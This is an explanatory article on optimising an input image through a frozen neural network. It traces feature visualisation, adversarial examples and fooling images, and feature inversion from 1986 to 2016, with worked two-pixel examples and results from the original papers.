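# Optimising an input image through a frozen network: style transfer, feature visualisation and adversarial examples

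## What it means to optimise an image while the network stays fixed

Input optimisation uses an already trained neural network to make or alter an image. A program runs the image through the network and measures how far the output is from some goal. It then works out how to change each pixel to bring the output closer, adjusts all the pixels slightly, and repeats the process. The network is called frozen because it stays the same throughout.

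Depending on the goal, the result may be a picture that strongly activates one chosen part of the network (feature visualisation, or activation maximisation), a photograph in the style of a painting (style transfer), or a photograph that looks normal to a person but that a classifier mislabels (an adversarial example). All three use largely the same procedure. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, a 2018 article in the online journal Distill, describes feature visualisation and style transfer as working "in roughly the same way", and an adversarial attack mostly needs a different goal and a tighter limit on how much the image may change.

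### Images, layers and gradients

A network takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers (Maji, 2026, *Adversarial examples, texture synthesis, and style transfer*), one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel.

A neural network is a function that turns this list into another list through a long chain of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The multipliers are the network's weights, and there are typically millions of them. An image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs one score per class. *Interpretability* (Krishna, 2025) gives the standard example, in which 3 × 224 × 224 numbers go in and 1,000 class scores come out. The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The scores are called logits and can be positive or negative and of any size. A further step,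 the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

The network's layers sit between the image and the logits. Many of them are convolutional, meaning that each holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums for one filter form a new grid called a feature map, and each number in it is an activation. For instance, a filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives large activations along certain vertical edges. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, one per channel. The network then usually sets negative activations to zero, and at intervals it shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small neighbourhood (pooling). Later layers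 apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can detect larger and more complicated patterns.

A loss is a single number that measures how badly an output misses a goal. Its gradient is a list with one entry for every variable that could change, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that variable rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. Moving the variables a small distance against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and repeating this step is gradient descent. Backpropagation is the usual way of computing the gradient. It works backwards from the loss to the weights or the pixels, combining the derivative of each layer with those of the layers after it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, point out that the method requires only computable derivatives. They rewrote two older, hand-designed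 image descriptors as small networks so they could apply the method to them too.

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images and their labels stay fixed, and input optimisation swaps these roles. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes its procedure this way, using the same backpropagation as training but adjusting the input image while the weights keep their trained values. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, explains adversarial attacks in the same way, except that the attack raises the loss, whereas training lowers it. The swap can take only a line or two of code. A University of Toronto course notebook loads AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, and gives the optimiser a random image as its only variable, so the weights stay fixed.

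The network's weights do not change while the image is optimised. Everything in the finished image comes from those trained weights and the choices of the person who set up the optimisation.

### The general form

Nearly every use of the technique fits one formula:

minimise L(f(x)) + λR(x) over x, with x in an allowed set S

Here x is the image, f is the frozen network up to the layer of interest, and L is the loss. R is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural or otherwise less acceptable, and λ sets how much it counts. The set S might contain every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, or only images very close to a given photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi used almost exactly this expression, without the constraint to S, for feature inversion, which means finding an image whose activations at some layer match those of a given image. When the goal is to maximise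 a quantity such as a logit, L is the negative of that quantity.

The formula leaves five choices open: the loss, the starting image, the constraint or penalty, the image parameterisation (the variables that represent the image, which need not be pixels) and the optimiser. The starting image and the optimiser do not appear in the formula, but they can affect the result because, for real networks, there is generally no single best image that can be reached from any starting point.

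### Two pixels and two features

A very small case makes the arithmetic visible. Take a grey image of two pixels with brightness a and b, both between 0 and 1, and a frozen network that computes two features:

h1 = 2a − b and h2 = a + b

The image (0.5, 0.2) gives h1 = 0.8 and h2 = 0.7. If h1 and h2 are the logits of two classes, the network predicts the first class by a margin of 0.1.

Suppose the aim is feature visualisation, and we want an image that activates h1. The gradient of h1 with respect to the pixels is (2, −1), so brightening a raises h1 and brightening b lowers it. Adding 0.1 times the gradient to the image changes it to (0.7, 0.1) and raises h1 to 1.3. A second step gives (0.9, 0.0) and h1 = 1.8, and a third would push both pixels out of range. Since h1 has no maximum, the optimisation needs a separate limit.

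An attack on the same image must make the second class win. The first class leads by h1 − h2 = a − 2b, which is 0.1, and the gradient of that lead is (1, −2). If the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.05, lowering a and raising b by the full 0.05 reduces the lead most. This step uses only the signs of the gradient. The image becomes (0.45, 0.25), with h1 = 0.65 and h2 = 0.70, so the second class now wins. Inkawhich's tutorial uses the same equal-sized step, where the new image is x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss), with any value below 0 set to 0 and any value above 1 set to 1.

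For the third use, take (0.8, 0.1) as a reference image whose features the first image should match. The reference has h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.9, so half the squared error is ½[(0.8 − 1.5)² + (0.7 − 0.9)²] = 0.265. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) uses a content loss of the same form to keep the layout of a photograph during style transfer. The gradient with respect to the pixels is (−1.6, 0.5), and a step of 0.1 against it gives (0.66, 0.15). This changes the features to 1.17 and 0.81 and reduces the loss to 0.0585. Further steps with the same step size would bring the image to the reference itself.

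Real networks are not linear, but the example is still relevant to them, at least for attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that the weakness is not specific to deep networks, since linear classifiers have it too. Two pixels are too few to show the effect of input size. Maji gives an example of a linear classifier with ten inputs and weights of plus or minus one, where nudging every input by 0.5 moves the score from −3 to 2 and the probability of the class from about 5% to 88%. Each nudge raises the score by 0.5, so the ten together raise it by 5. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same kind, nudges of about 0.00003 would raise it by the same amount.

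### Many images, one set of activations

In the two-pixel case, the two features together determine the image: a = (h1 + h2)/3 and b = (2h2 − h1)/3. Knowing only h1 is not enough, because different images can share the same value. The images (0.4, 0.0), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 1.0) all give h1 = 0.8, as does every other point on the line between the first and the last, from a dark image to a bright one. Knowing only h2 is not enough either, since it is the sum of the two pixels and swapping them leaves it unchanged.

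The same happens in a real classifier on a much larger scale. It reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000, so around any image there must be at least 149,528 independent directions in which small changes leave the logits almost unchanged. Pooling and setting negative activations to zero also discard information, and the loss builds up with depth. Gatys and colleagues could reconstruct a photograph almost perfectly from the lower layers of a network, while reconstructions from higher layers kept the objects and their arrangement but lost the exact pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi took the 1,000-number code that a classifier computes just before the softmax and produced five different reconstructions from it, which they describe as "practically equivalent" for the model.

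Discarding some information is desirable, since a classifier that gives the same answer in sunlight and in shade has to ignore the lighting at some stage. But a network can also ignore differences that a person would notice and respond to differences that a person would miss. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found changes to photographs that people could hardly see but that changed the predicted class. Mahendran and Vedaldi see no conflict between that result and their own reconstructions, because the changes are a fine, structured noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Input optimisation, however, follows the gradient, which need not lead to natural images.

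So a low loss guarantees little about how the image looks. The Toronto notebook, for example, starts from random pixels and takes 100 steps to make AlexNet classify the image as a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog. It uses no penalty and limits only the range of pixel values. The comment under the resulting picture is "That's a disappointment!", and students who optimise for corn instead can expect a similar result.

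### The five choices

Three papers from 2013 to 2015, one for each use, filled in the general form as follows.

| | Feature visualisation | Style transfer | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Simonyan and colleagues | Gatys and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
| Loss | Minus the logit of a chosen class | Content loss against a photograph plus style loss against a painting | Classification loss for a chosen wrong label |
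| Starting image | All zeros (the average training image) | White noise | The photograph under attack |
| Constraint or penalty | Penalty on the squared size of the pixel values | None beyond the two losses | Penalty on the size of the change; pixels between 0 and 1 |
| Parameterisation | Pixels | Pixels | Pixels (as a change added to the photograph) |
| Optimiser | Gradient ascent | Gradient descent | L-BFGS, which also estimates curvature from past gradients |

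The style loss compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of channels are active together but not where in the image.

A small change in the loss can lead to a different image. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit of a class rather than its probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. In the two-pixel network, the probability of the first class depends only on h1 − h2, so its gradient points along (1, −2). A step of 0.1 in that direction gives (0.6, 0.0), where h1 is 1.2 and h2 has dropped from 0.7 to 0.6. The earlier step along the gradient of h1 raised h1 to 1.3 but also raised h2 to 0.8. When Simonyan and colleagues maximised the probability on a real network, the class was less visible in the images.

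The starting image matters because gradient descent moves downhill from it, so it can determine which minimum is reached. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this with the function (z² − 1)², which has minima at z = 1 and z = −1. With small steps, descent from any nonzero start reaches the minimum with the same sign. A loss over 150,528 pixel values may well have a great many minima. For style transfer, *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) shows results after 500 iterations from the painting, the photograph and noise, while *Neural Style Transfer*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, starts from the photograph. An attacker has less freedom because the result has to stay close to one particular picture.

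"Close" usually means inside a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance ε of the original. The ball's shape depends on how distance is measured. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number, and L2 distance is the straight-line distance. The two-pixel attack moved the image by 0.05 in L∞ and about 0.07 in L2. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces the chosen label, rather than fixing a radius in advance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that this problem can be very hard to solve directly, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classification loss, and searched for the weight that gave the closest adversarial example. Constraints and penalties are therefore interchangeable to some extent.

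The limit on how much an attack may change an image depends on a judgement about what still counts as the same picture. In Inkawhich's tutorial, a handwritten-digit classifier gets 98.7% of images right with no attack, 90.6% when each pixel may change by up to 0.1, and 16.5% when the limit is 0.3. At 0.3 the changes are easy to see, but a person can still read the digits.

The variables can be pixels or any other numbers that a differentiable calculation turns into an image, because backpropagation can continue through that calculation. Fourier coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of waves, are one option. The choice of variables can affect the result even though each image's loss stays the same, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives four reasons. Some variables make the problem easier to optimise. A change of variables also alters how large a region of starting points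 leads to each solution. Some sets of variables can express only some images and so act as a constraint. Others describe a different object, such as the surface of a 3D model, which the program has to turn into a picture before the network can process it.

The number of steps ranges from Inkawhich's one to the several hundred taken by Mahendran and Vedaldi, who smoothed the path with a running average of recent gradients. The length of the steps can matter as much as their number. In *Gradient Ascent*, a university lecture, Athitsos attacked the classifier ResNet50V2 in 264 attempts, using 24 photographs and 11 wrong labels for each. The method had no penalty or norm ball, so the images stayed near the photographs only because the ascent began there, took short steps, and stopped after 200 of them or as soon as the probability of the wrong label passed a threshold. It succeeded 239 times,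 and 259 times with steps ten times as long, but the longer steps made the images noisier and took them further from the originals. The starting image and the step length therefore in effect constrained the result.

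## Preferred images and adversarial examples from one procedure, 1989 to 2015

### Running a trained network backwards

Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, looked for an input that would make an already trained network produce a chosen output. If t is the chosen output, their method minimises

‖f(x) − t‖²

over the input x in repeated small steps, while the weights stay fixed. They reported that the answer is not unique and depends on where the search starts. They proposed to use the method to find out which features a network detects and to test how reliable it is.

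Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, had already pointed out that the calculation used in training can also give the gradient with respect to the inputs. His example was a much simplified version of NETtalk, a network that turns written words into speech sounds, which he ran backwards to try to spell words from their pronunciation. Linden (1992), in *Re: Network Inversion*, a message to an internet newsgroup, named Williams's paper as the earliest publication he had found. He described his own work with Kindermann, which included experiments on handwritten digits, as independent of it.

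Linden also recalled that the 1989 paper had pointed out how easily inversion produces "counterexamples", inputs very near the boundary between two classes. A person could label them correctly and add them to the training data, which would move the boundary. The suggestion resembles later work on adversarial examples, but an input near a class boundary need not look like a real digit, and Linden did not say what his counterexamples looked like.

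### Images that strongly activate a unit or a class

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, replaced the target output with a single unit inside the network. A first-layer filter can be displayed directly as a small picture, but the weights of deeper layers cannot, and they wanted pictures of what those layers respond to. They called the method activation maximisation. If h(x) is the unit's total input, before the function that squashes it to between 0 and 1, the objective is

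maximise h(x) over x, subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit the activation could grow for ever, as h1 = 2a − b did in the two-pixel network. With ρ = 1, the best image for h1 points along the weights (2, −1), which gives (0.89, −0.45) and h1 = 2.24. The same holds for any first-layer unit, whose best image is a scaled copy of its own filter. The second pixel has a negative brightness, and Erhan and colleagues allowed this too. They tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 for digits but got worse results, and they argued that a picture of a filter need not be a possible photograph.

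For deeper units, they started from random pixels, stepped along the gradient, and rescaled the image after each step to the average norm of the images in the dataset. They stopped when the activation no longer rose much. The networks had three layers and learned without labels from either the MNIST collection of 28 × 28 handwritten digits or 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs. They considered the pictures for third-layer units complex but still interpretable. These pictures looked more like parts of images than whole training examples.

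Erhan and colleagues were surprised by how little the starting image mattered. They tried nine random starts for each unit, and most led to roughly the same image and a similar activation, although the objective is not guaranteed to have a single maximum. When they ran each finished image through the network and recorded every unit in the layer, the unit the image was made for usually responded most strongly. The networks were small and the images very small, so these results did not show that a large classifier would behave the same way.

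Simonyan and colleagues took the method to ImageNet, using a network with five convolutional layers and 1.2 million labelled training photographs. The labels made one thing easier, because each output unit belonged to a known class. Their objective was

maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the logit of class c and I is the image, measured as a difference from the average training image. The gradient of the penalty term is −2λI, so each step pulls every pixel back towards the average in proportion to how far it has moved. If the logit were linear in the pixels with weights w, the maximum would be at I = w/(2λ), which is again a scaled copy of the weights. A penalty on the norm and a fixed norm therefore do much the same job.

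The pictures were partly recognisable. Simonyan and colleagues remarked that a single image combined different aspects of a class's appearance. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune described dog faces, fox ears and cup handles in the pictures, with features such as the ears repeated across the image.

In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) used one objective for both inversion and preferred images, changing only the loss term. They traced inversion back to at least Linden and Kindermann.

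Simonyan and colleagues also used the gradient without optimising anything. They computed the gradient of a photograph's class logit with respect to its pixels and kept only the absolute value of each entry. The resulting map tends to be bright where the object is. With a colour-based segmentation step added, it located objects with an error of 46.4% in an ImageNet competition. The winning system, which had been trained on marked object positions, had an error of 29.9%. The researchers explained that a large entry marks a pixel where a small change affects the score a lot. An attacker needs the same information, along with the sign of each entry.

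### Small changes that alter the label

In December 2013, the same month as the class images, Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example". They wanted the smallest change r that makes a classifier assign a chosen wrong label l to a photograph x:

minimise ‖r‖ over r, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where f here outputs a label. In practice they minimised the weighted sum mentioned earlier:

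c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss is low when the network confidently assigns the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues used a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their limits (a "box constraint") and repeated the optimisation for different values of c. A larger c pushes r towards zero, so the smallest perturbation should come from the largest c at which the label still changes. They wrote "minimum c", which looks like a slip. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives a clearer version and writes the first term as the squared L2 distance.

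The objective for adversarial examples closely resembles that of Simonyan and colleagues, since both reward one class and penalise distance from a fixed image. Simonyan and colleagues measure distance from the average of the training set, which produces a picture of the class. Measuring it from a particular photograph instead produces that photograph with a different label.

In the two-pixel network, the smallest change that removes the first class's lead can be calculated exactly. At the image (0.5, 0.2), the lead is a − 2b = 0.1. The shortest path to zero runs against the lead's gradient, (1, −2), and its length is the lead divided by the gradient's length, 0.1/√5, or about 0.045. This gives the change r = (−0.02, 0.04). At the new image, (0.48, 0.24), both logits are 0.72, and a slightly longer step in the same direction makes the second class win.

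Szegedy and colleagues attacked several kinds of digit classifier, from linear models to networks with two hidden layers. They also attacked AlexNet and a car classifier they had built on QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They reported always finding an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. The AlexNet examples they printed all received the label "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per pixel value, averaged over 64 examples, was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

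The digit classifiers needed larger changes, averaging between 0.058 and 0.086 for networks with hidden layers and between 0.062 and 0.14 for linear ones. The most resistant linear model had very strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but it got 20% of unaltered test digits wrong. Random noise did far less damage. Noise of size 1.0 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them still received the right label, whereas adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

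To see where such sensitivity could come from, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. Large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would have ruled them out.

### Transfer to other networks

More unexpectedly, some adversarial examples also worked on networks that had not been used to make them. On digits, perturbations made against one network with two hidden layers produced a 20.3% error in a smaller network of the same type, which made no errors on the original images. In the opposite direction the error was only 6.6%. Some other high error rates in the same experiment are probably not due to transfer. The linear model with very strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the images perturbed against the smaller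 network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the original images.

A second experiment tested whether the networks had to share training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half, trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second, and perturbed the separate test images. A and C had the same design, and B had different layer sizes. The error rates for perturbations made against A were as follows.

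| Change to the test images | Size | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest change that fools A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same direction, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Between networks with no training images in common, the smallest perturbations caused error rates of only 5% to 8%. Enlarging them raised this to 22% to 50%, so the direction of a perturbation seems to transfer better than the exact image. This makes sense if the networks have similar boundaries in slightly different places, because the smallest perturbation only just crosses the first network's boundary and may fall short of the second's.

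### Did visualisation lead to the discovery?

Later authors have described adversarial examples as a product of visualisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, count the altered photographs in Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper among the "early AM visualizations" (AM stands for activation maximisation). This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the 2013 paper does not go as far as saying that adversarial examples came from visualisation.

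Szegedy and colleagues did inspect units in the first half of that paper, but they searched a set of real images for those that activated a unit most, rather than optimising pixels. Random combinations of units picked out sets of images as coherent as those for single units, so they questioned whether single units have a special meaning. They then turned to adversarial examples by asking whether a network that generalises well to new photographs also gives stable answers for images very close to a photograph it already classifies correctly. They did not describe how they first came across an adversarial example.

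They certainly knew the earlier technique, since they cited the 2009 report and its first author, Dumitru Erhan, was one of them. This makes a connection plausible but does not establish it. For inversion, Linden's remark about counterexamples is better first-hand evidence of a connection, though he did not claim that a person would mistake the counterexamples for ordinary images.

### The fast gradient sign method

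Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets of image space. These pockets would be so improbable that ordinary test images never fall into one, but so densely spread that one lies near every image, much as a rational number lies near every real number. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, proposed a simpler explanation and a much faster attack.

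Let J(x) be the loss for the correct label and g its gradient with respect to the n pixel values. For a small change η, the loss is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The attacker can then choose each ηᵢ separately, and the best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. In short,

η = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It changes each pixel by an equal-sized step, as in the two-pixel attack, and needs only one gradient calculation. It keeps the signs of the gradient and discards the sizes, the reverse of what Simonyan and colleagues did with a similar gradient to make their saliency maps.

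Each pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. For a linear score w · x, whose gradient is w, the calculation is exact, and the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If m is their mean, the total is εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

If a colour image has 150,528 numbers, the weights have a mean size of 0.01, and ε = 0.007, the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In a two-class linear classifier, this reduces the probability of the right class from 99.9% to 2.6%. A random pattern of +0.007 and −0.007 changes every pixel by as much, but most of its effects cancel. If all the weights have the same size, a typical random pattern moves the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.027, which is nearly 400 times less.

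The paper's best-known example uses the same ε, 0.007, on a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels the original as a panda and the altered version as a gibbon, although the two look identical. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to differences below the precision of its input.

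Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25 on MNIST. A linear softmax classifier then misclassified 99.9% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes to the digits are easy to see, unlike those to the panda. The researchers defended the size of the changes by arguing that the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

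### How far the linear explanation goes

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, rather than too irregular. Designers choose units that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, but this means that small changes to the input can add up. The success of a one-step attack supports this explanation, since the attack relies on a linear approximation. So does a plot of the logits for one digit against the perturbation size ε, in which the lines consist of nearly straight pieces. The wrong answers also cover a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

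The account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If many different networks end up resembling the linear classifier that the same data would produce, a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the others, often the same errors. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near stored reference points. When both models in a comparison were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The difference fits the hypothesis, but the RBF figure is well above chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not account for every shared mistake.

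Averaging several networks hardly helped, as one would expect if they share a weakness. A group of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against the whole group and 87.9% of those made against one member. Training on adversarial examples worked better, reducing a maxout network's error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The main objection, made by Tanay and Griffin (2016) in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, is that increasing n, the number of pixels, does not by itself make images easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin agreed that the effect of the perturbation, w · η, grows in proportion to n. But the original score, w · x, grows too if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio between them stays the same. They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then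 at 200 × 200, which is about 50 times as many pixels. Both had an error of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

This is a strong but limited reply to the claim that high dimension alone causes the problem. Tanay and Griffin made the large digits by interpolation, so most of the new pixels nearly repeat their neighbours, and w · x is bound to grow along with w · η. If the signs of the weights have little to do with the pixel values, the terms of w · x mostly cancel, so the score grows only with the square root of n and much of the original argument still holds. Which case is closer to a real network depends on its weights and on natural images, not on the number of pixels.

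Tanay and Griffin also showed that a linear classifier need not have adversarial examples. In their toy problem, the left half of each image is random noise and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. Following its gradient turns black into grey and then white, so by the time the classifier confidently assigns the new label, a person would agree with it. They argued that even the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet look like fine noise. They proposed instead that adversarial examples arise when the class boundary lies very close to the data. The boundary can tilt in directions in which the training images hardly vary, which brings it closer to them without affecting accuracy.

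*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that image space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If the linear explanation were literally true around a photograph, the step to an adversarial example should stay within one region or cross very few. It crossed many, and the gradient sign directions tended to cross more regions than random directions did. The paper concludes that this contradicts the explanation's basic assumption. This rules out the strict version, but a function with many small bends can still follow a straight line fairly closely over a distance, which is all the one-step attack needs. The attack therefore works whether or not the explanation is complete. Linearity does not explain why the harmful directions in deep networks mean so little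 to a person.

### Fooling images

An adversarial example starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly. Nguyen and colleagues searched without a starting photograph for any image that a network would classify with high confidence. They had hoped for recognisable images, but most were unrecognisable, and they called these fooling images.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly used evolution, which needs no gradient. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for every class. It repeatedly picks one of these, randomly alters a copy, and runs the copy through the network. The copy replaces the stored image for any class on which it scores higher. The algorithm altered either the pixel values directly or, in a second parameterisation, a small network that computes the colour of each pixel from its coordinates (a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN). A CPPN tends to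 give images with symmetry and repetition.

For LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, both parameterisations reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. The images looked like static or abstract strokes. AlexNet was harder to fool with direct changes to pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images with at least 99% confidence. With the CPPN, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

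Many of these patterns were related to their class. The starfish image contained orange and blue, the baseball image had red stitching on white, and the remote control image had a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They inferred that the network had learned local features of each class more than the object's overall structure, since real photographs rarely contain so many rows of buttons.

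They then tried gradient ascent, as Simonyan and colleagues had, but maximised the class probability and started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added. They stopped when the probability reached 99.99%, and the images were mostly unrecognisable. Regularisation made the images more recognisable and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

Fooling images also transferred between networks, though usually with less confidence. Two copies of AlexNet, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them, but both gave that label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to about 20% of such images.

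Goodfellow and colleagues objected that such a long search was unnecessary. They fed random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it assigned a probability above one half to some digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. A linear softmax classifier did the same for 59.8% of the noise images, and an RBF network for none. To obtain a chosen class on CIFAR-10, they added one gradient step to a noise image. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They thought the striking patterns in the evolved images came from the way the algorithm builds images and were not needed to get the network's classification. They accepted that a single step might work less well with more classes than CIFAR-10's ten.

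The two groups broadly agreed about the cause. A classifier divides all of image space among its classes, including the vast regions that contain no natural images. Ordinary training does not make it uncertain there, so an image can be far from every training example and from any class boundary. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise call such networks essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them.

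Nguyen and colleagues tried to teach the network that such images belong to none of the original classes. They added a "fooling images" class to the training data, retrained the network and evolved new images against it, repeating the cycle for MNIST. The retrained MNIST network still gave many of the new images a confidence of 99.99%. Continuing for 15 rounds did not help, although fooling images by then made up a quarter of the training set. Retraining worked much better for the ImageNet network, where one round with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

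The ImageNet result is less reassuring than it looks, because the retrained network had learned to detect the style of the image generator, which is easier to tell from photographs than from simple digits. Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 CPPN images that people had bred on a public website to look like things, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to reject every random noise image in their test, but adding one gradient step to the noise fooled it again.

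### Preferred, fooling and adversarial images

The procedures overlap so much that the definitions have to rest on the result and on what a person sees in it.

| | Preferred image | Fooling image | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of the network | The highest activation found for a chosen unit, channel or class | High confidence in a class | A wrong label, or one chosen by the attacker |
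| Judgement of a person | Plays no part in the definition | Sees no member of that class | Still sees what the original image showed |
| Distance from a given image | No limit | No limit | Usually small |

An image can be both preferred and fooling. The pictures that Nguyen and colleagues made by gradient ascent are preferred images for their classes, and they are fooling images because people cannot see the class in them. A preferred image for a dog class is not a fooling image if it clearly shows a dog. A fooling image need not come from optimisation, since plain noise can be one.

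In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write that ascent from random pixels often leads to fooling images, while ascent from a real photograph easily leads to adversarial examples. The starting image is a good guide to the usual result but does not determine it. In the black-and-white toy problem, the attack starts from a real member of one class and ends at a real member of the other, so the classifier has made no mistake. Step length also matters. When Goodfellow and colleagues kept increasing ε along the gradient sign direction from a handwritten 4, the image went from correctly classified to adversarial, and eventually became rubbish that the network classified with extreme confidence.

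## Texture synthesis, style transfer and DeepDream, 2014 to 2016

### Recovering an image from its activations

Feature inversion extends Linden and Kindermann's method to the inner layers of a large classifier. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph x₀ through a frozen network and kept only Φ(x₀), its activations at one layer. Starting from random noise, they searched for the image x that minimises

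‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

The first term is zero when the activations match exactly, and the division puts different layers on a similar scale. R₁ sums the sixth powers of the pixels' differences from the average image. A sixth power grows very quickly for large values, so this penalty keeps the pixels in range.

R₂ is the total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Each pixel x contributes

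[(right neighbour − x)² + (neighbour below − x)²]^(β/2)

The exponent β determines how much larger the penalty is for sharp edges than for gradual changes. Suppose the brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of five pixels. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise is a single jump or four steps of 0.25. It therefore doesn't discourage sharp jumps, and the reconstructions contained isolated spikes. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the single jump but only 0.25 in total for the four steps. This removed the spikes but also softened the real edges.

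Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 photographs that the network had not trained on. As in the reconstructions by Gatys and colleagues, detail faded with depth, but even the later convolutional layers gave blurred but still photographic pictures. The last layers, in which every unit is connected to the whole previous layer, gave pictures assembled from parts similar to those in the original. For a photograph of a flamingo, these layers produced several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. Information about what is in the image evidently survives through more layers than information about where it is.

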